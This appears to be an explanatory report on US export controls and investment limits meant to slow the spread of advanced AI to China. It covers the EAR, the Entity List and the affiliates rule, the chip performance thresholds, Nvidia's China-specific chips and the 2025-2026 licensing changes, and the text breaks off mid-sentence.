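# Export controls and investor divestment as limits on the spread of advanced AI

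## What is controlled, and what counts as an export

Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. In the United States, the main rules for civilian goods with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In October 2022, BIS used them to target Chinese AI development, with controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Treasury also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, and some investors sell their holdings voluntarily.

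Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the two terms cover the same systems.

### From capital to a model in use

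A developer of advanced AI needs capital to buy or rent processors, which run by the thousand in data centres. It uses them to train a model by running large amounts of data through the model and adjusting its internal numbers, called model weights, until its output improves. The trained weights and the architecture, the plan for combining them, make up the working model. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run.

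American measures act on these links very unevenly.

| Link | What the developer needs | What the United States does there |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Money for chips, staff and power | The Treasury bans some investments; some investors divest voluntarily |
| Chip-making | Fabrication equipment, high-bandwidth memory | BIS licenses equipment and memory, including much that foreign firms make |
| Chips | Processors for data centres | BIS licenses sales by type of chip, destination and buyer |
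| Data centres | Many chips working together, owned or rented | BIS licenses chips bound for centres that rent large capacity to Chinese companies |
| Training | Data, methods, computing time | Little directly; limits on chips and data centres restrict the computing time |
| Finished model | The weights | No standing control specific to weights since November 2026 |
| Use abroad | Customers who download or query the model | Almost nothing where the developer is Chinese |

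Even within hardware, the controls expanded in stages. The early ones concentrated on processors, though a processor also needs fast memory beside it. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* recounts, and issued new rules on chip-making equipment.

### Two different aims

Debates about these measures often conflate the aim of keeping American inputs (chips, equipment, money and know-how) from Chinese developers with the aim of limiting the AI systems those developers sell or publish abroad. Export law can directly serve the first aim, but it can do very little about the second because of the limits of American jurisdiction.

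BIS can require a licence only for an item that is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which defines the phrase, covers everything located in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and certain foreign products of American technology. It also covers foreign-made items if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value, or more than 10 per cent for a few heavily embargoed destinations. For some sensitive equipment, any amount is enough. If a company in Hangzhou trains a model on its own code and licenses it to a bank in Brazil, the EAR do not apply to the sale unless American technology is in the model in one of these ways.

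BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden administration framework for licensing chips and models worldwide, could have covered such a model. It created a control category for certain model weights and extended American jurisdiction to weights in that category produced anywhere in the world, if the developer used controlled chips to produce them. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In an interim final rule released on 16 November 2026, it removed both the category and the extended jurisdiction, as National Law Review (2026) reports. Even if enforced, the framework would not have covered published weights, because the EAR exclude software and technology that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction.

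The remaining means are indirect. A chip shortage can weaken a Chinese developer's next model or leave the developer with too little computing power to serve foreign customers. Washington can also try to influence the customers. Holland & Knight cite a Reuters report of November 2026 that officials had discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. But a developer short of chips can still publish the models it has, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

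### Item, end user, end use

BIS has three ways of deciding which transactions need its permission.

Item controls depend on what is being exported. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips that meet certain performance thresholds fall under 3A090, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. The exporter uses the number and the destination to determine whether it needs a licence.

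End-user controls depend on who receives an item. The best known is the Entity List, which names organisations to which nobody may send items subject to the EAR without a licence. BIS usually refuses these licences. BIS also applies a headquarters test. Since late 2023, the chip controls have covered any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (the EAR's Country Group D:5), according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Without this test, a Chinese firm could have bought controlled items through a subsidiary in a country with looser rules. Below, "restricted-country companies" means companies covered by this test.

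End-use controls depend on what an item will be used for. For instance, BIS requires a licence for items that will go into a supercomputer in China. These controls apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the end use, which under the EAR includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid them by not asking.

One shipment can be subject to all of these controls. For example, a server maker selling racks of advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence under the November 2026 rule because of the destination alone. BIS put Malaysia among five countries with a high risk of diversion, in which chips go on to a user or use that the declared sale did not cover. If the buyer has an American parent, the seller can file monthly reports instead. If the buyer is on the Entity List or belongs to a Chinese group, the seller needs a licence for that reason too. And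 if the data centre rents more than a set amount of computing power to restricted-country companies, the end-use control applies even to an American-owned operator, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Licences and who grants them

A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. Many items subject to the EAR don't need one, and some that otherwise would qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing, conditional permission. The exporter first judges whether a licence is needed and can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion. Under the EAR, only BIS can determine whether an item is subject to the rules and what they require.

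BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule, by sending it what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

The stated review policy for licence applications matters as much as the licence requirement itself. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a licence. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason to grant the licence, which for most commercial sales amounts to a ban. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. In October 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to China, but the policy is now more mixed. The law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists case-by-case review for certain lower-performance chips bound for China, a presumption of denial for other transactions involving embargoed countries, and a presumption of approval for several other destinations,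 including the United Arab Emirates.

BIS has formal authority, but that does not mean it controls policy. Its own announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the November 2026 rule. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it.

### Goods made abroad

Foreign factories make many of the chips and much of the equipment that the US government wants to control, and these goods may never enter the United States. BIS claims jurisdiction over them through the foreign direct product rule, which is actually a set of rules. Each rule has two conditions, and a product must meet both.

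A product meets the first condition if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, such as chip-design software. It also meets the condition if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is a product of American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Using one essential American-designed tool can therefore bring a foundry's output under American law.

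The second condition concerns where the product is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. Some versions apply only when particular companies on the Entity List take part in the transaction, while the version for advanced chips applies to any destination in the world.

An advanced AI chip that a foundry in Taiwan makes with American equipment meets both conditions, so it is subject to the EAR from the start. The exporter must then work out whether the particular sale needs a licence. On grounds of destination, a sale to China would need one, but a sale to an ordinary Japanese manufacturer would not. The chip stays subject to the EAR even if another company mounts it in a foreign-made server. BIS kept this worldwide version in November 2026 when it discarded most of the Diffusion Rule.

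BIS went further for chip-making equipment in December 2024. A foreign machine can now fall under US controls merely because it contains a chip made with American technology, and BIS tells exporters to presume that it does. Mondaq concludes that the rules touch virtually every such machine in the world. That fairly describes their potential reach, but the licence requirements are narrower because they depend on the type of machine and its destination. For one class of equipment, however, BIS does not apply its strictest content test if the exporting country already controls the machine. Japan has controlled advanced chip-making equipment of this kind since July 2023, and the Netherlands since September 2024.

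The United States can also extend its legal jurisdiction abroad more easily than its inspections. BIS may check foreign buyers before and after a shipment, but its officials are to follow the host country's laws as far as possible.

### How an AI capability crosses a border

The EAR count more than shipments as exports. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes any transmission out of the United States, and also the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. The law treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an American chip company shows controlled design data to an engineer in California who is a Chinese citizen, that is treated as an export to China. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, lists oral briefings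 and site visits as ways a deemed export can happen.

The EAR also cover reexports, in which an item goes from one foreign country to another. They cover in-country transfers too, in which an item's end user or end use changes within the same foreign country, even if the item does not move.

These definitions work well for physical shipments of chips. If a dealer in Singapore sends controlled chips on to Shenzhen, that is a reexport, and the only difficulty is detecting it.

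Export controls are hard to apply to rented computing power. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, while a customer in China sends in data and receives results. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR, because the provider sent the user no commodity, software or technology. The November 2026 rule regulates the hardware instead. It requires a licence for chips bound for such a centre, and it treats switching installed chips to restricted renting as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale doubt that existing law supports all of this, noting that BIS had backed a bill to supply the authority and that Congress had not passed it. By its terms, the rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out.

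A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Sending the weights abroad is a transmission in the ordinary sense. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, says that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. However, a company may store well-encrypted files on a foreign server without exporting them, as long as it keeps the means of decryption from third parties and does not deliberately store the files in an embargoed country. The EAR does not cover published material, so it does not apply to freely published open-weight models, whether the developer is American or Chinese.

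A foreign user who queries a model over the internet sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Whether this exchange counts as an export is unsettled. The question came into dispute in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models.

Foreign developers can still acquire a model's capabilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities from its models by systematically querying them. The weights never leave the American company's servers, so a control on copying them would not stop distillation. The developer still needs chips to train its own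 model.

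## The Entity List: how a company is listed and what follows

When BIS first published the Entity List in 1997, it named organisations involved in making weapons of mass destruction, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York study *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). BIS widened the grounds for listing in a 2008 rule. Under the current BIS regulation, the government may list anyone it reasonably believes to be involved in activities that go against American security or foreign policy interests. A significant risk of future involvement is enough, so a company can be listed without having broken any law.

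### From proposal to published entry

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy sit on it, the Treasury joins where appropriate, and Commerce takes the chair. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lays down the procedure:

1. Any member agency sends a proposal to the chair, who circulates it to the others.
2. The committee votes within 30 days, unless its members unanimously agree to postpone. A majority is enough to add a name.
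3. An agency that dislikes the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. A case also moves up a level if the deadline passes without a majority.
4. The final decision counts as every agency's consent to publication, including that of agencies that voted against it. BIS then drafts the amendment to the list.

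The company gets no hearing before the vote. The procedure sets a deadline for voting but none for publishing, and since BIS is part of Commerce, the department can leave an approved listing unpublished. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of this in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips. He told CNBC that other departments had agreed on the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026).

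A published entry gives the organisation's name, the items that now need a licence and the policy for reviewing applications. The accompanying notice states the legal basis and the reason for the listing, sometimes in a single sentence. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) lists one group of companies for, among other things, supporting military-civil fusion, China's policy of turning commercial technology to military use. As is usual, the notice requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR and sets a presumption of denial.

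The committee can also choose not to publish anything and have BIS send an "is informed" letter instead.

### What a supplier must do

A supplier must check the parties to each sale against the list, and needs a licence if a listed organisation is the purchaser, an intermediate or final consignee, or the end user. Where the entry covers all items subject to the EAR, the supplier needs a licence even for ordinary office computers and commercial software that other Chinese customers can buy freely. The BIS regulation also withdraws the licence exceptions, apart from a few that protect civil aviation safety in India and Pakistan. A supplier may still release certain technology and software without a licence for work on technical standards.

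Suppliers to an AI developer in China already need licences for advanced chips because of the item and the destination. Listing the developer extends the licence requirement to everything else they might ship to it, and usually makes a refusal more likely. BIS reviews some lower-performance chips for China case by case, for example, but would normally apply a presumption of denial if the buyer were listed. Under the EAR, a listing restricts only what goes to the company, so it doesn't stop Americans from buying its products, investing in it or downloading its models.

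BIS can make an entry more or less strict. For SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, it applied the presumption of denial only to items uniquely required for making chips at 10 nanometres or below. It can make an entry stricter by adding "Footnote 4", which brings more foreign-made goods under US control when the listed company is involved. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, criticised BIS for leaving the footnote off the Megaspeed entries. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is unlawful wherever it is made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips supports BIS on that point, though the footnote could still matter for less advanced chips.

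To get off the list, a company writes to the committee's chair with its reasons. The agencies vote on the same timetable as before, but they must agree unanimously to remove or modify a listing. Any one agency can therefore block a removal unless a higher body or the President overrules it, whereas adding a company takes only three votes when four agencies are voting. The company cannot use the EAR's appeals procedure against the decision. The committee also has to review the list, which BIS says it does every year, and look for affiliates to add and names to remove.

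### The AI companies on the list

BIS first added a large group of AI companies to the list in October 2019, in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Of the 28 Chinese organisations it added, 20 were government bodies, nearly all of them police bureaus in Xinjiang, and eight were companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to the Entity List* (2019). Hikvision and Dahua made video surveillance equipment, and iFlytek made voice recognition software. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu were AI firms known for face recognition. The other two companies worked in forensic data analysis and nanotechnology.

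The government listed the organisations on human rights grounds, not because of how advanced their AI was. It accused them of taking part in surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities (WorldECR, 2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the listing would stop the use of American technology to repress these minorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. BIS applied a presumption of denial, according to EY's *US Bureau of Industry and Security adds 28 Chinese entities* (2019). Beyond trade in goods, the listing led the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to begin reviewing a joint project with SenseTime.

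By 2025 the stated grounds had become military. On 15 January, five days before President Biden left office, BIS listed Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM language models. BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) says that Zhipu's companies had helped modernise China's military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. This ground is much closer to a concern about frontier capabilities than the 2019 one, because the objection is to the research itself.

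The Trump administration continued in March 2025 with 80 additions from several countries. Twelve of them, eleven in China and one in Taiwan, concerned AI and supercomputing for users close to the Chinese military. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* breaks the twelve down as follows:

- Six were subsidiaries of Inspur, China's largest server maker. BIS alleged that Inspur had illegally obtained American hardware to build servers for customers who included clients tied to the People's Liberation Army.
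- Four had helped to develop exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion operations per second. They had supplied Sugon, a supercomputer maker already on the list.
- The last two were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. BIS tied both to AI models and advanced chips for military use.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called on Washington to "stop generalizing the concept of national security", according to Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*. The complaint has some basis because the listing standard is broad. The committee can list a research institute if it reasonably believes that the institute's work poses a significant risk to American interests, without having to show that any particular American item reached a weapon.

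### Subsidiaries and the 50 per cent rule

The Federal Register notice (2025) on Zhipu names ten companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. BIS had to name each one because a listing did not extend to a legally distinct subsidiary. This approach left a gap in Inspur's case, where the parent was listed in 2023 but six subsidiaries were not added until March 2025. In the meantime, a supplier could sell to an unlisted subsidiary if the goods needed no licence on other grounds and the supplier did not know that the goods would go on to the parent.

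BIS tried to end this with the affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, a day before BIS published it. The rule automatically extends a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company in which it owns 50 per cent or more. BIS modelled this ownership test on one the Treasury has long used for financial sanctions. The rule also covers owners on BIS's Military End User List and some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

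BIS adds listed owners' stakes together, so the rule covers a company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The rule also applies to indirect ownership. If a listed company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of a server business, the server business is covered, even though the listed company's indirect share is only 30 per cent. The test is ownership rather than control, so a company whose only listed owner holds 49 per cent is not covered, even if that owner appoints the whole board. Companies in the United States are also exempt, whoever owns them.

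If an affiliate's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest set applies to the affiliate, even if it comes from the owner with the smallest stake. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) adds that an exporter who knows a customer has a listed part-owner, but not the size of the stake, must find out or apply for a licence. Before the affiliates rule, checking names against a published list was enough for most sales. Under the rule, exporters have to investigate who owns their customers, which is hard in many countries because of the state of company records.

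The rule was in force for six weeks. At a summit in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend it, and China agreed to suspend new restrictions on exporting rare earths, a group of metals that defence, car and chip companies need. China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025). The one-year suspension of the rule began on 10 November. It came from a deal with China but covers the affiliates of listed companies from every country, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

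BIS's suspension rule (2025) provided for the affiliates rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. It published the extension on 9 November, the day the original suspension ran out. Bessent had announced on 24 September that the two governments were extending their trade truce to the same January date. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS left the text of the affiliates rule unchanged and put off considering the public comments on it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) found no public explanation from BIS beyond the need to extend the pause, but the dates match those of the truce. In early December 2026, the rule was due to return within weeks unless BIS acted again.

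The suspension matters less for advanced chips than for goods that only a listing would restrict, such as ordinary servers and components. For advanced chips, the headquarters test already covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### Approved, but not on the list

The United States bargained openly over the affiliates rule, but its handling of individual companies was less visible until June 2026. Reuters then reported that the committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the entries. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), which carries the report, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said at least 75 of the Chinese entities worked in advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI modelling. Other companies awaiting listing had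 supplied Russian drones that turned up in Poland. Another source said officials had also identified dozens of companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

According to these sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay, but said it used many tools every day, including the Entity List. The sources' account of Kessler's motive is hard to check, but anyone can verify that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, called this the longest break in more than a decade.

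The government's case against DeepSeek had been public for a year. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced American chips through shell companies in South-east Asia. If the committee accepted these claims, DeepSeek met the listing standard. But the regulation sets no deadline for publishing an entry, so officials could hold it back without reversing the committee's decision.

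BIS resumed additions to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed and six linked companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. All seven were in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) repeated that Washington had held off on listing DeepSeek and CXMT.

However, under President Biden, the Defense Department put CXMT on a different list, which Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires it to keep of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The 1260H list restricts what the Pentagon may buy and from whom. It doesn't require export licences, so an American supplier may still ship CXMT anything that the EAR don't restrict on other grounds. Press reports obscure this difference by calling both lists blacklists.

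#### The dispute over holding back

Luck compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole, in which "you've got to keep whacking the moles". Companies change names and set up new front companies, so a list that nobody updates loses its effect, and he thought the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said the pause showed trade policy "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". In *Back & Forth 5*, a CSIS debate, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman argued more broadly against using export controls as bargaining chips. They feared that earlier concessions over chip sales had made the controls look negotiable. The same worry applies to listings, because a company that expects its listing to wait for the next round of trade talks has time to stock up.

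The first argument for restraint is that China can retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths and showed in 2025 that it would restrict them. It also lists American companies, including ten in June 2026. If a new American listing led China to bring back the rare-earth restrictions, the harm to American manufacturers could outweigh the benefit of restricting one Chinese company.

The importance of a listing therefore depends on what it would deny the company. Listing DeepSeek would deny it fairly little, because every chip exporter knows the company, its suppliers already need licences for advanced chips, and anyone could still download its published models. Failing to list obscure trading companies matters more. One of Reuters' sources made this point about the drone suppliers, whose names an American exporter would not recognise until BIS published them. If the administration was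 trying to avoid offending Beijing, it had more reason to hold back listings of well-known companies than of obscure ones, but it seems to have held back both.

### What listings cost American suppliers

The New York Fed study by Crosignani and colleagues is the fullest measurement of the domestic costs. They collected every Chinese addition to three BIS lists: the Entity List, the Military End User List and the Unverified List, a milder list for foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. They counted 732 distinct entities, 425 of which had been on the Entity List. They then used a commercial database of business relationships to find the American companies that had been selling to these entities.

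They first estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market and other standard factors, and used this to predict its returns around the day BIS announced the listing of a customer. They attribute the difference between the actual and predicted returns, called the "abnormal" return, to the announcement. Across 250 such events from 2010 to 2022, involving 156 suppliers, the shares lost an average of 2.5 per cent over 20 days, mostly in the first few. The average supplier lost $857 million, which, multiplied by 156, gives the study's headline loss of about $130 billion.

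The headline figure is the sum of market reactions over more than a decade, not an annual cost, and it measures what investors expected to lose. To measure the effect on the businesses themselves, the study compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated change |
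|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6 per cent |
| Employees | Down 6.6 per cent |
| Operating profit | Down by 25 per cent of its average level |
| Cash flow | Down by 20 per cent of its average level |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers | Up 50 to 75 per cent |
| New Chinese customers | Down 60 to 68 per cent |

The last two rows show that suppliers pulled back much further than the law required. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared more companies would be listed, or that unlisted customers would pass goods to listed ones. The suppliers did not make up the loss elsewhere. Three years later, they had no more customers in the United States than before, and the share of their customers in allied countries had not grown. Banks also lent them less in term loans and charged them more.

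Where BIS had listed a Chinese customer several times under different names, the main comparison kept the case only if the first listing had also caused the largest fall in the supplier's share price. This removed 17 of the 156 cases and tends to select suppliers that a listing hurt, so it calls for some caution. The researchers report similar, though noisier, results with those cases included. The data also end in 2022 or 2023, and most listed customers were in telecommunications, transport and electronics. Listing a software-heavy AI developer such as Zhipu might cost American suppliers much less.

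*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a newer Census Bureau paper, finds similar results for the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected companies sold less of the restricted goods to Russia, as intended, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

Girishankar and Borman accept that controls cost American companies sales. They argue that the companies' position against foreign competitors is what counts, and that the greater danger is a foreign rival taking the sale and helping China catch up. The New York Fed study partly supports them. After a listing, the targeted Chinese companies found new domestic suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue, especially those in allied countries. The study cites ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing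 machines, which kept selling to Chinese companies for years after American firms had to stop.

Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the study and was the other participant in the CSIS debate, concludes that controls reduce American leverage and push China towards independence. He also concedes there is little evidence on how large this effect is. The study counts suppliers and their revenue, but does not measure whether Chinese replacement parts perform as well as the American parts they displaced.

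## Licences for AI chips: thresholds, sales to China and Beijing's response

An American supplier needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to China, whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List. BIS defines advanced chips using thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which anyone can calculate from a chip's specifications. But it has changed the thresholds several times, and once restricted a chip that fell below all of them.

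### How BIS measures a chip

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models consist mostly of these operations. The formula counts each one twice because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately. A manufacturer's figure for operations per second already includes this doubling, so in practice TPP is that figure, in trillions, times the bit length.

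The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same TPP for both. If the TPP differs between formats, the highest one counts.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon, in square millimetres. (Strictly, only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts, but every current AI processor uses it.) Since October 2023, BIS has controlled data-centre chips in two bands:

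- The main band covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower band covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips that the maker did not design or market for data centres, such as gaming cards, escape both bands unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

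BIS needs the density test because buyers can join small chips together. Under a TPP limit alone, Nvidia could have split its H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, into four smaller chips that each scored below 4,800.

The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for models in which half the weights are zero, but BIS doesn't count the higher figure. The chip's TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article for investors, similarly equates 12 million TPP with roughly 750 H100s, or about 16,000 each.

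Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for the lower band. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that the H100 is up to 6.69 times as fast.

With a TPP of 2,368, the H20 also needed a density below 3.2 to stay out of the lower band, which required at least 740 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 and ran it at about 15 per cent of the speed, which gave the H20 a density of 2.9.

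### What TPP leaves out

TPP does not measure memory, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100. It has 96 gigabytes to the H100's 80, and can read 4,000 gigabytes per second to the H100's 3,350. This reading speed, called memory bandwidth, is very important for inference, or running a finished model.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does about two operations with each. A model with 70 billion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read all of these weights about 57 times per second and the H100 about 48 times, so a single user would get at most that many tokens per second. Memory speed sets this limit, since even the H20 could do the arithmetic for more than 2,000 tokens per second.

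The H20 loses this advantage when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can then read the weights once and use them for everybody, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. On these figures, the H20 reaches that limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295, ignoring the memory that each conversation takes up. Training also handles data in large batches, so it suits the H100 far better. A company can still train on H20s if it has enough of them. According to Tom's Hardware, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, pointed to reports that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s.

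These are the makers' published figures for the chips in this story, with TPP calculated from them:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
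| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

### Rules and redesigns, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, BIS controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

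A year later, BIS dropped the condition on data exchange and added one on performance density. It wanted to catch chips designed to fall just under the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. It also extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and introduced the headquarters test. Nvidia then produced the H20, again cutting only the feature that BIS measured. The H20 computed more slowly but kept its memory and its fast links to other chips.

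The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went well beyond China. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy almost freely.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed barred.
- Every other country, including Singapore, Malaysia, India and Poland, got an allowance of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders and operators that BIS had vetted did not count towards it.

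The allowances would have made it harder for Chinese companies to use third countries to obtain chips they could not buy at home. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before it was to take effect. Reuters links the resulting gap in controls to the growth of data centres in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips. BIS closed part of that gap in November 2026.

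In April 2025, the administration restricted the H20 without changing any threshold. It told Nvidia directly that sales to China now needed a licence because the chip "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The requirement also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia told investors that the requirement applied to any chip matching the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, which TPP does not measure.

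The administration reversed itself in July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the company's revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*. Moolenaar objected to the reversal, but proposed a moving limit rather than a return to the old ban. The limit would allow sales of chips only slightly better than the best China could make in large numbers. American companies could then compete with Huawei, the telecoms company that makes China's leading AI chips, without giving Chinese developers chips much better than Huawei's.

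His proposal depends on the words "in large numbers". Huawei's best chip comes fairly close to a single H200, and press reports suggested that Huawei's progress had influenced the next decision.

### The opening to the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25 per cent. AMD and Intel were to get the same terms. The H200 matches the H100 in computing speed and has faster memory. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) puts it at roughly six times as powerful as the H20.

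BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A licence application now gets case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits sit just above the MI325X, and a Blackwell chip such as the B200 fails both. To qualify for this review, the exporter must certify that:

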